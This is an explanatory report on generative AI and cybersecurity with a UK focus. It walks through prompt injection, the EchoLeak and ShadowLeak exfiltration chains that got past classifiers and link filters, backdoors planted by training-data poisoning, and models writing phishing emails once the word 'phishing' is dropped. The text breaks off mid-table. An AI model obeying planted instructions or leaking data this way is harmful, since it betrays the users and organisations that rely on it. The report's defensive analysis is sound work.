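# Generative AI and cybersecurity: risks to organisations and the prospect of large-scale attacks on national infrastructure

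## How a cyberattack works and what national infrastructure consists of

Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems and their data from people who have no right to read, change or disrupt them. Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound. It introduces new weaknesses into organisations that adopt it, and attackers use it to deceive people, find flaws in software and break into networks.

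People often confuse two questions. The first is what risks organisations face now from the AI they use and the AI that attackers use. The second is whether AI could make it feasible to attack a whole country by cutting off electricity, water or payments so widely and for so long that ordinary life stops. Evidence on one question doesn't apply to the other. A gang that can lock up a retailer's computers may not know how to stop a city's water supply, which depends on different machines and takes different knowledge to disrupt. The United Kingdom is a useful case for both questions because its government publishes yearly counts of serious incidents and a scale for ranking them.

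The generative AI that matters most for security is the large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. On its own, a model only produces text. It can write a command that lists the machines on a network, but it can't run that command. An AI agent is a model with tools attached. A surrounding program runs the commands the model writes, feeds the results back to it and repeats the cycle until the task is done or somebody stops it. The same cycle can be used to repair a network or to break into one. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes agents as having a goal, authority and the autonomy to act without human operators. How much an agent can do depends on the model and on the tools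 and accounts its operator gives it.

### The stages of an attack

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's data or systems until money is paid. A ransomware attack is a good example to follow from start to finish because its early stages look much like those of espionage or sabotage. Suppose the target is a food wholesaler with a few hundred staff.

The gang starts with reconnaissance, finding out what systems the wholesaler runs and who works there. Much of this is public. Job adverts name software, staff list their roles on professional networking sites, and anyone can look up which of the company's machines can be reached from the internet. Often the gang comes across the wholesaler only because it searched the internet for a particular flawed product that the wholesaler uses. According to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*, the National Cyber Security Centre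 (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that leads the UK's cyber defence, believes most attackers don't care which sector their victims are in.

The attacker next needs to gain initial access to the target's systems. One way in is through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. The code or procedure that uses it is called an exploit. Once the software's maker knows about a flaw, it can issue a patch, a correction that each customer then has to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has not had time to fix, so even careful customers have no patch to install.

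Attackers can usually do without zero-days. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that even state-linked intruders often got in through flaws that already had a patch. Customers are slow to install patches. *Lessons for organizations from the Verizon 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the median time to fully fix a vulnerability as 43 days, a figure from the American telecoms company Verizon, which analyses breaches worldwide each year. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of those already under attack, down from 38% the year before.

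The other common way in is to log in as somebody else. The gang may send an employee a deceptive email, which is phishing, or buy a stolen password. In Verizon's data on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, 31% began with exploited vulnerabilities and 13% with stolen credentials. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports NCSC figures for large organisations, in which 88% of incidents began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote-working services. Attackers can also get in through a supplier. In 2013 thieves stole the credentials of an air-conditioning contractor and used them to take about 40 million payment card records from the American retailer Target, according to *When Cyber Attacks Get Physical* (2026) by the law firm TLT.

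The first foothold usually gives the gang little access. If it has the account of a clerk in the wholesaler's accounts department, it can open little beyond what the clerk can. So it tries to gain higher privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator, perhaps by exploiting a second vulnerability on the clerk's machine or by finding a password that someone saved in a file. It then uses those rights to log in to one machine after another. It tends to do this with the company's own remote-management tools, which makes the intrusion hard to tell from ordinary maintenance. The most valuable machine to reach is often the server that controls who can log in to what.

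The gang can now reach its targets: the order system, the customer records and the backups. It copies data that would embarrass the company and disables the backups, because a company that can restore its systems has less reason to pay. Then it does the damage that everyone notices, encrypting hundreds of machines at once and leaving a demand. The wholesaler's lorries still work, but they stand idle because nobody can see what to load.

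The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which estimates the cost of major incidents, put the cost of the ransomware attack on the car maker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion and of those on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op at £270 million to £440 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Nation states responsible for ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks against UK*. Most attempted attacks do much less damage. In the government's 2025/26 survey, 38% of businesses reported phishing and 1% reported ransomware, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*.

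A spy would follow the same path but stop before the last step, staying hidden for as long as possible. A saboteur would go to the end but destroy the data instead of holding it for ransom. In each case the defenders have several chances to stop the attack, and help with one step, such as writing a more convincing email, doesn't get an attacker past the others.

### Office computers and the machines that run physical processes

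Everything the gang touched at the wholesaler was information technology (IT), meaning computers that store and process information. Operational technology (OT) consists of computers that run physical processes. Its basic unit is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged industrial computer. Many times a second, it reads sensors, applies fixed rules and sets its outputs accordingly. For example, if the water in a tank falls below a certain level, the PLC starts a pump. Control-room software displays the PLCs' readings, raises alarms and lets an operator change a target pressure or open a valve remotely. Engineers use a separate program to write the PLCs' rules.

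Attackers who reach the control-room software or the PLCs may be able to change what the equipment does. They can't do this directly from the office network alone, though an attack there can still stop a physical service, as with the idle lorries. To produce a particular physical effect, attackers need to understand the process well enough to know which valve an output moves and how the plant's independent safety devices will respond.

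According to TLT, OT is often weakly protected because its designers built it to be durable and reliable, and for years it was separate from corporate networks, so few people worried about intruders. Companies later connected it so they could analyse its efficiency and manage it remotely, but spending on security did not keep up. For example, Eastern Eye's *A hidden weakness in supermarket fridges put Britain's food supply at risk* describes how British companies took thousands of refrigeration controllers off the open internet in autumn 2026, after attacks on similar equipment had spoiled food in other European countries. Some pulled out the cables and had staff check temperatures by hand.

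PLCs are also harder to patch than laptops. An office can restart its computers overnight, but a treatment works or power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and its engineers will first want the supplier's assurance that the new software won't disrupt the process. Sometimes no patch is available, because the supplier has gone out of business or ended support, or because the device lacks the memory and processing power for modern protections. It is also hard to justify replacing an old machine that still works. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, attributes much of this to money. Martin quotes his complaint about organisations that keep end-of-life systems running and put off upgrades for "cost efficiency".

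Office systems age too, and POST reports that in 2024 "risky legacy" systems made up 28% of the UK public sector's IT. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, has named high costs, a lack of skills and divided responsibility among the obstacles to replacing them. A government review in 2025 found that funding tended to go to programmes with quick, predictable returns, which replacing a working system seldom offers.

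### What counts as critical

Critical national infrastructure (CNI) is the set of services that a country cannot do without. The UK government's definition, as POST sets it out, turns on consequences. An asset belongs to CNI if its loss or compromise would significantly reduce the provision of essential services, have significant economic or social effects, or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The government has designated 13 sectors in which such assets operate:

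- chemicals
- civil nuclear
- communications
- defence
- emergency services
- energy
- finance
- food
- government
- health
- space
- transport
- water

Not everything in these sectors is critical. A village shop sells food, but the country can manage without it. An attack can also disrupt critical organisations by hitting their suppliers. After an attack on one NHS supplier in June 2024, hospitals postponed 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Attacks outside the 13 sectors can still do serious economic damage, as the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did. The sectors also depend on one another. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, and almost everyone needs communications, so a long failure in one sector can spread to others.

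### Who attacks, and why

States have the most resources. They employ intelligence officers and military specialists, can spend years on one target and do not need to earn the money back. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reports Horne's view that Chinese agencies show an "eye-watering level of sophistication". In the same article, a Google analyst described China-linked activity as quiet, persistent and focused on equipment at the edge of networks, such as routers, and called Russia the most visible and disruptive threat. According to Horne, Iran almost certainly uses cyber operations to help repress people in Britain whom it regards as a danger to the regime. North Korea seeks money as well as information, and some of its hackers take jobs at UK firms under false identities.

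Horne said in a 2026 lecture that state adversaries are "prepositioning", or gaining footholds in the technology beneath CNI now so that they could cause mass disruption in a conflict later. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against largely American infrastructure. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* covers the same lecture, in which Horne said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting UK CNI and its "supporting ecosystem" within a year, and that about 75% were believed to be linked to states. This is probably milder than constant sabotage, because the count includes suppliers as well as the infrastructure itself, and a state-linked incident may be espionage. Martin Riley of the security firm Bridewell told Infosecurity Magazine in April 2026 that the firm was not seeing Russian state actors target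 British OT and CNI directly "in volume right now".

Criminals want money, and ransomware remains the most common threat to most firms. They range from lone fraudsters to organised businesses with specialists for each stage of an attack. They choose victims whose systems are easy to break into and who are likely to pay. They have some reason to avoid causing a national emergency, because it would draw far more attention from police and intelligence agencies without increasing the ransom to match. But a gang can cause one by accident if it misjudges what its victim is connected to.

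Politically motivated groups, or hacktivists, want attention for a cause or harm to an opponent. They generally have less skill and money than states and attack whatever unpatched systems they find. But Horne warned in April 2026 that if Britain were in or near a conflict, it would probably face hacktivist attacks "at scale", with disruption like that of major ransomware attacks but no option of paying to recover (The Straits Times, *UK must brace itself for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says*). Such groups are not always distinct from governments, since a state can encourage a group or pose as one. POST also lists insiders, who already work in the organisation and do not need to break in.

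### How the UK ranks incidents

The NCSC and UK law enforcement sort incidents into six categories by the harm they cause or threaten, and call those in the top three "nationally significant".

| Category | Name | Typical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life |
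| 2 | Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large share of the population |
| 3 | Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or on local government |
| 4 | Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation |
| 5 | Moderate | Attack on a small organisation |
| 6 | Localised | Attack on an individual |

Category 1 is a workable definition of a "large-scale" attack on a country. As far as the public record shows, no incident in the UK has reached it. The NCSC counted none in the year to August 2025. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary of the following year's figures, mentions none either, and it would be unlikely to omit one. The worst incidents have been in Category 2. There were 18 in the year to August 2025, up from 12 the year before, and CPO Magazine cites the attacks on Marks & Spencer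 and the Co-op as typical examples.

The NCSC's yearly totals run from September to August. The 2023–24 totals come from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*, and the totals for the two later years come from CPO Magazine and ITPro.

| Year | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
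| 2024–25 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2025–26 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The fall from 204 to 80 is hard to reconcile with Horne's statement on 22 April 2026 that the NCSC was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week. That rate would mean more than 130 incidents between the start of September and the day of the speech, well above the full-year total of 80. Either Horne's average reached back into the previous year or the NCSC changed how it sorts incidents, and neither techUK nor ITPro explains the discrepancy. The counts are therefore an unreliable guide to whether things are getting better or worse.

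The categories are more useful than the totals, particularly for interpreting warnings about infrastructure. For example, the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical national infrastructure by 2028. An attack that locked the computers in one water company's billing office would fulfil that forecast, even if it didn't interrupt the water supply.

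## Weaknesses in the AI systems that organisations use

If the food wholesaler gives its office staff an AI assistant that can read their email, search the company's files and send messages, the gang can get in by emailing instructions to the assistant. It no longer needs a flaw in the mail server or an employee who clicks on the wrong link. Adopting AI brings other weaknesses too, including older ones that also occur in AI systems, but this one is the hardest to repair.

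### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. Without any access to the recruiter's system, a candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as a single piece of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction.

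A language model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document because it processes all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developers' instructions, the user's question and the attacker's document are all part of that sequence, and nothing in the model's design separates commands from material to work on. Training can make a model more likely to favour the developers' text, and developers can label outside text. But the labels are tokens too, so both measures make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out.

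SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for nearly 30 years, looks similar at first. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. A badly written website might build a command by joining its own words to whatever a customer types into a search box, and a customer who types a piece of SQL can then make the database return its contents. Programmers can reliably prevent this by having the website send the command with a gap in it and send the customer's text separately to fill the gap, so the database only ever treats that text as something to look up.

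A language model has no separate channel for the document, so prompt injection can't be cured the way SQL injection can. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in December 2025 that comparing the two is therefore dangerous, because a security team that thinks it is dealing with another kind of SQL injection will install a product to fix it and move on. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed in that way. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that somebody with less authority can trick into using its authority for them. He says that if an organisation can't accept the risk that remains after precautions, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

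He is especially wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an instruction. Logging is useful because attackers usually need several attempts, and the failed ones leave traces. He also worries about timing, because companies are now putting language models into most of their applications. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had similarly become a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches to change how people built those sites.

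### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step.

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the system searches the emails and files that the employee can open and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. These can include text from a stranger's email. Microsoft had foreseen this and used a classifier (a program that sorts text into safe and suspicious) to check for planted instructions. Aim worded its email as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, and the classifier did not flag it. Aim also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer.

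The attacker then needed a way to get data out, because Copilot could not send email by itself. A web address can carry data, since requesting it sends whatever is written in it to the server. The planted text made Copilot write confidential details into a web address and include it in the answer as a link. Copilot's output filter removed outside links in the usual format but missed those in a less common format.

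Up to this point, the attack still needed the employee to click. Aim removed that step by presenting the address as an image, which the chat window tried to load automatically. The window would load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data on to the attacker's server. The employee would have seen a broken image at most.

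The safeguards failed for different reasons. The classifier and the link filter had to recognise an attack by its appearance, so a change of wording or format could bypass either one. The list of approved sites was a fixed rule that rewording could not bypass. It failed because of one bad entry, which an engineer can remove. This supports David C's advice to rely mainly on ordinary, predictable software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model produces.

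Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The same paper covers ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. The agent visited the attacker's address from the provider's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no known victims. In both cases, researchers showed that the attack worked on a widely used product with safeguards in place, but not that criminals were using it.

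### Agents with more permissions than they need

David C's rule for judging the damage is to assume that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. The table applies this rule to the wholesaler's assistant. The attacker is a stranger who knows an accounts clerk's email address, and the assistant can open whatever the clerk can.

| What the assistant can do | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
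| Read mail, search files and send messages | It finds the payroll file and emails it to the attacker. It also writes to customers from the clerk's address, giving new bank details for their payments. |
| Read mail and search files | It can't email anything, but data can leave through a link or image, as in EchoLeak. If the chat window blocks those too, the clerk gets a false answer. |
| Read mail and send messages | The files are out of reach. The mailbox is not, and it may hold contracts and password-reset links. Fraudulent messages to customers are still possible. |
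| Search files and send messages | The attacker's email never reaches the model. The attacker must first get a document into the company's files, perhaps as an invoice. If that works, the files can leak. |
| Read mail only | The clerk gets a false summary. The mailbox can leak if the chat window loads outside links or images. |

Removing an assistant's ability to send messages helps most, provided that every other route out is also closed. EchoLeak, for example, worked on an assistant that couldn't send email. Removing file search limits what an attacker can steal. This matters more than people expect, because employees often have access to far more folders than they ever open, and a search tool will look in all of them.

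A milder option is for the assistant to write drafts and leave the clerk to press "send". This works only as long as the clerk reads the drafts, and the clerk may stop reading them after 200 good ones. The company could also let the assistant email only its own staff. That would keep the payroll file inside the company, but the assistant could still send the finance director a false payment request. David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it is processing text from that person. A stranger has no right to search the wholesaler's files, so the assistant couldn't search them while it was dealing with a stranger's email.

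That rule would prevent nearly everything in the first row of the table. It would also stop the assistant from looking up a late order when a customer writes to ask about it, which may be the job the wholesaler bought the assistant to do. The permissions that make an assistant useful are often dangerous, so I expect many organisations to grant them anyway.

### Confidential data in outside services

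Data can also leave an organisation without any attacker. For example, an employee who wants help with a spreadsheet might paste it into another company's chatbot. The text goes to that company's servers and may stay in the chat history, where anyone who steals the employee's password can read it. Depending on the account's terms, the provider may also use the text to train later models. Unlike personal accounts, business accounts usually have stricter terms and let the employer see who is using the service.

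Security people call the use of unapproved AI tools "shadow AI". Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) ranks it third among the non-malicious actions that lead to data leaks. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the report behind this press release as saying that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". The press release's summary line is therefore wrong to say that the use of unapproved AI tripled to 45% of employees. A better measure of the problem is the 67% of users who reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. They submitted source code most often.

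An employer can block the well-known chatbots, but staff who find them useful can use them on their phones instead. Offering a comparable approved tool probably works better. Software that scans outgoing text can catch card numbers and other fixed patterns, but it is much less likely to detect next year's pricing plan summarised in an employee's own words.

Choosing an approved tool also takes some care. One charity told interviewers for the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) that it used "closed-source AI" so that its information would stay internal. This confuses the privacy of the model with the privacy of the data. The maker of a closed model keeps the model's files private, but users normally send their data to the maker or a cloud company. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can run on the charity's own computers without sending data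 out.

Organisations that train models on their own records face a further risk called model inversion. An attacker asks the model many questions and works out from the answers what was in the records. Organisations can reduce this risk by controlling who can query the model, but the only complete protection is to leave sensitive records out of the training data.

### Flawed code

A request for software usually describes what the program should do but not what it should prevent. If a wholesaler asks a coding agent for a tool that unpacks compressed files from suppliers, the tool may handle every normal file correctly and still let a specially crafted one overwrite files elsewhere on the server. The person who asked for it will test it on a normal file, see that it works and start using it.

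Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested how often coding agents write insecure code. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked six agents to rebuild it at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program. The instructions never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, depending on the agent. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that worked and was secure in 25.1% of tasks. Letting an agent take more steps didn't make its code safer.

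The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, and every task sits at a point where a human programmer had already made a mistake. The benchmark measures what happens when a mistake is easy to make and nobody points out the risk, so the result doesn't mean that three quarters of AI-written programs have security flaws.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports a milder result. The company, which sells tools for checking code, has tested more than 100 models since its programme began, again without mentioning security in the prompts. It puts the average pass rate at 56%, almost unchanged in a year. Its averages by model size all fall between 51% and 53%, so the 56% must come from a different set of models. The best model passed 68% of the time. The pass rate was 63% in Python but 30% in Java. Models trained specially for coding did no better than general ones. Veracode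 tested the models without the tools and reviews that a software team would add.

AI-generated code in actual use appears to have fewer vulnerabilities. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) reports a scan of 7,703 files on the code-sharing site GitHub that were labelled as AI-generated, and 87.9% of them had no identifiable vulnerability. Much ordinary code involves no security decision, which probably explains most of the difference. But over 90% of the files came from ChatGPT, and developers who label their AI code may be more careful than those who don't.

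These rates are hard to interpret without a comparison to code written by people. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 functions written by people with versions that AI models wrote from descriptions of the same functions, using the same scanners on both. In Python and Java, the AI versions drew more security warnings, and more severe ones, although they were about half as long. In C, where programmers manage the computer's memory themselves and often make mistakes, the human versions drew more high-severity warnings. Most of the models were old by 2026 standards. The researchers also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from a set chosen for being prone to problems, and about a third of its answers drew security warnings. Scanners flag suspicious patterns, which are weaker evidence of a vulnerability than a successful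 attack.

AI may also change how flaws spread. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined changes to the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects, apparently because the developers had used the same models. An attacker who understands one such passage can look for it elsewhere. Flaws also spread within a single company's software. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents identical tasks next to either secure or insecure existing code. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was 35.4% lower beside the insecure code. Warning the agents about the existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

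That last result is also encouraging, because agents wrote safer code beside secure examples than with no examples. Cleaning up old code therefore improves new code too. Automatic scanning catches some of the remaining flaws, and AI itself is getting better at finding them. Human review helps where reviewers have time for it. *AI Code in the Wild* found that flaws introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files where review was shallow. Review is likely to get shallower as agents produce more code.

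### Compromised components

Besides a model, an AI system needs software libraries, plug-ins and connectors to mailboxes and databases, and organisations get many of these from outside suppliers or free public sites. If an attacker tampers with one, the organisation installs the malicious code with the product and gives it whatever access the product needs. Ordinary software has long had this problem, but AI adds some new versions of it, such as model files in older formats that can run hidden code when opened. Coding models also sometimes refer to libraries that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious library under the invented name for developers to install.

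Connectors are attractive to attackers because they hold tokens. These are digital keys that let one service into another without a password, and are different from the tokens that models read. In 2025 attackers stole such keys from Salesloft, whose Drift product is a chat tool for sales websites, and used them to take customers' data from another company's service. They did not need to trick a model. Kiteworks, which has a commercial interest because it sells data-security products, expects breaches through AI connections to follow this pattern.

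Most of the defences are standard. An organisation can keep a list of its components, install only versions it has checked, and give each connector a short-lived key with very limited access. Digital signatures confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was harmless when the publisher signed it. Harm is especially hard to rule out in a model, because nobody can read through its billions of numbers to find out how it will behave.

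### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change what the model does. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Much of the training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. In October 2025, researchers from AISI (the UK government's AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers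 inside a model). Half of them had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. The rest, all in the two smaller sizes, had half or double that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each made of some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

The attack was meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. It counted as a success if perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the rise was above 200.

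The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. This was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens on which the largest models were trained. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, they would have needed 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They also used poisoned examples in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a purpose, to teach Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

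The study's results are far from a practical attack. Producing gibberish is a nuisance, but a backdoor that made an agent leak files in a particular situation might take many more examples. The largest models in the study are much smaller than frontier models. Companies also give their models a lot of further training before release, and the study didn't test whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive it. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filtering the developer does.

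Still, the study shows that scale alone does not protect large models from poisoning. Developers can filter their training data and look for backdoors afterwards, but ordinary testing is unlikely to find one because a poisoned model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger. Most organisations don't train models from scratch, so they rely on the developer to do this work. They have more control over fine-tuning, where they can at least check who supplied the examples.

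### How common the incidents are

The most detailed figures come from a yearly study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM (2026) funds and analyses. It covers 602 organisations around the world that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the share of breaches that involved AI systems at 21%, up from 13% the year before. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the rate among organisations in general must be lower. A share of 21% would also be only about 126 organisations, and the finer breakdowns are based on fewer still.

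Within that group, the two most common causes, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised plug-ins, applications and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). ASIS's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that supply-chain compromise was the most common cause a year earlier. The typical AI breach therefore seems to begin in the ordinary software around the model. Prompt injection was among the most expensive kinds of breach, at an average of $5.89 million, and model inversion cost $6.07 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches overall. Some organisations also reported data poisoning, though it is doubtful that many victims would recognise it.

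IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on who and what could use their AI systems. Only 40% of all organisations in the study used such controls, but the share was much lower among those with a breach (8%), which suggests that the controls help. The difference may be somewhat inflated, because people judge their controls more harshly after a breach. Controls on agents' accounts are also often missing. Baker Donelson reports that 46% of organisations secure the accounts and keys that software uses in AI work, and that only 36% of those monitor how the accounts behave.

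Incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. Part of that increase may come from more organisations looking for them. In the previous year's study, IBM (2025) found that 8% of organisations didn't know whether anyone had breached their AI systems. An attack like EchoLeak would also be hard for its victims to notice.

The best UK source is the government survey already mentioned, for which the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. It shows how well prepared businesses are, but does not count attacks on AI systems. Among all businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools, rising to 45% of large ones. Of those that were using AI, adopting it or considering it, 24% had security measures for it, another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The share with security measures may be higher among actual users, since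 the group includes businesses that were only considering AI.

### The Code of Practice and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of rules for organisations that build or run AI systems. It justifies a separate code for AI by citing risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, which general software rules don't cover well. The law firm Lewis Silkin's guide, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), reports that the code has 13 principles in five phases.

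| Phase | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Design | Train staff in AI threats according to their roles, design for security as well as performance, assess the threats and keep people responsible for the system |
| Development | Keep track of models and data, secure the infrastructure and the supply chain, document data and prompts, and test before release |
| Deployment | Tell users how the system uses their data and what its limits are |
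| Maintenance | Supply security updates and monitor how the system behaves |
| End of life | Dispose of models and training data safely |

After a public consultation, the UK government added the last phase, with a new principle on retiring a system or transferring it to somebody else, and recognised "data custodians", who control the data that a system uses, as a separate group with duties. The wholesaler buys its assistant from a supplier, so the relevant duties are those of a system operator. It can't rewrite the supplier's filters, but it can decide which folders the assistant searches and whether anyone reads the logs.

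The government also took the Code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI first published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and David C organises his advice on prompt injection around the specification. In January 2026 it became a European standard, EN 304 223, which sets minimum security measures throughout an AI system's life. The government intends to update the Code to match, according to Wired-Gov, a site that republishes official notices.

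An organisation could follow all 13 principles and still be open to prompt injection, since the principles cover managing the risk and no one knows how to remove it. Buyers also have trouble checking whether a supplier complies, because ETSI is still developing the assessment method, TS 104 216. Until it is ready, a supplier's claim to meet the standard is hard to compare with other suppliers' claims.

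## Phishing, cloned voices and other deception with AI

Attackers use prompt injection to trick models into misusing their access, and they also use models to trick people who have access. Ordinary phishing sends the same email to thousands of addresses. Spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient, which works better but used to take far more effort because somebody had to research every target.

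### The steps of a targeted message

Suppose the gang wants the password of an employee at the food wholesaler who can approve payments. It first has to choose which employee to target. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers asking models to map the finance, security and HR departments of large companies. They could have done this by hand from public profiles, so AI mostly saves them time.

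Gathering facts about the target used to be the slowest part of spear phishing. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) prepared messages to four people by hand, spending about 23 minutes on research and 10 on writing for each. Their automated tool did both for about four cents. Its research was accurate and useful for 88% of targets and described the wrong person for 4%.

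A model can write a fluent phishing email in any major language. Safeguards do little to prevent this, because a good phishing email looks like a good business email. Most models refused when the team asked for a "phishing email" but complied when it asked for an "email".

If the target writes back, the attacker needs a plausible answer. The best evidence on using AI for this comes from romance-baiting scams, in which workers befriend victims for weeks before steering them towards fake investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of whom had been trafficked into scam compounds in Southeast Asia. All 34 they interviewed about AI said they used ChatGPT daily, typically to polish messages, translate them or draft replies.

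The team also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with a person and an AI. The volunteers believed both were human. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the person 18%. The human partners recommended a different app and had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might do better. The insiders knew of no scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, and that senior staff took over to extract the money.

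### AI against human writers

Early experiments were small. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* reports that in a test of GPT-4 on 112 people, 37% clicked on the model's emails, 74% on emails that people wrote using an established method, and 62% on emails that combined the two. In 2024 Heiding's team tested newer models on 101 people, mostly from universities. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing, 54% for both human experts' emails and fully automated ones, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. A journal published this experiment in June 2026, but the results describe 2024 models. The comparison with human experts also favoured the AI, because it tailored each email while the experts wrote a single one for their whole group.

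Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. Starting with only an email address, the AI searched the web for facts about its owner and used them to write a personalised message. For comparison, an experienced researcher had seven minutes per person to do the same.

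| Type of email | Sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
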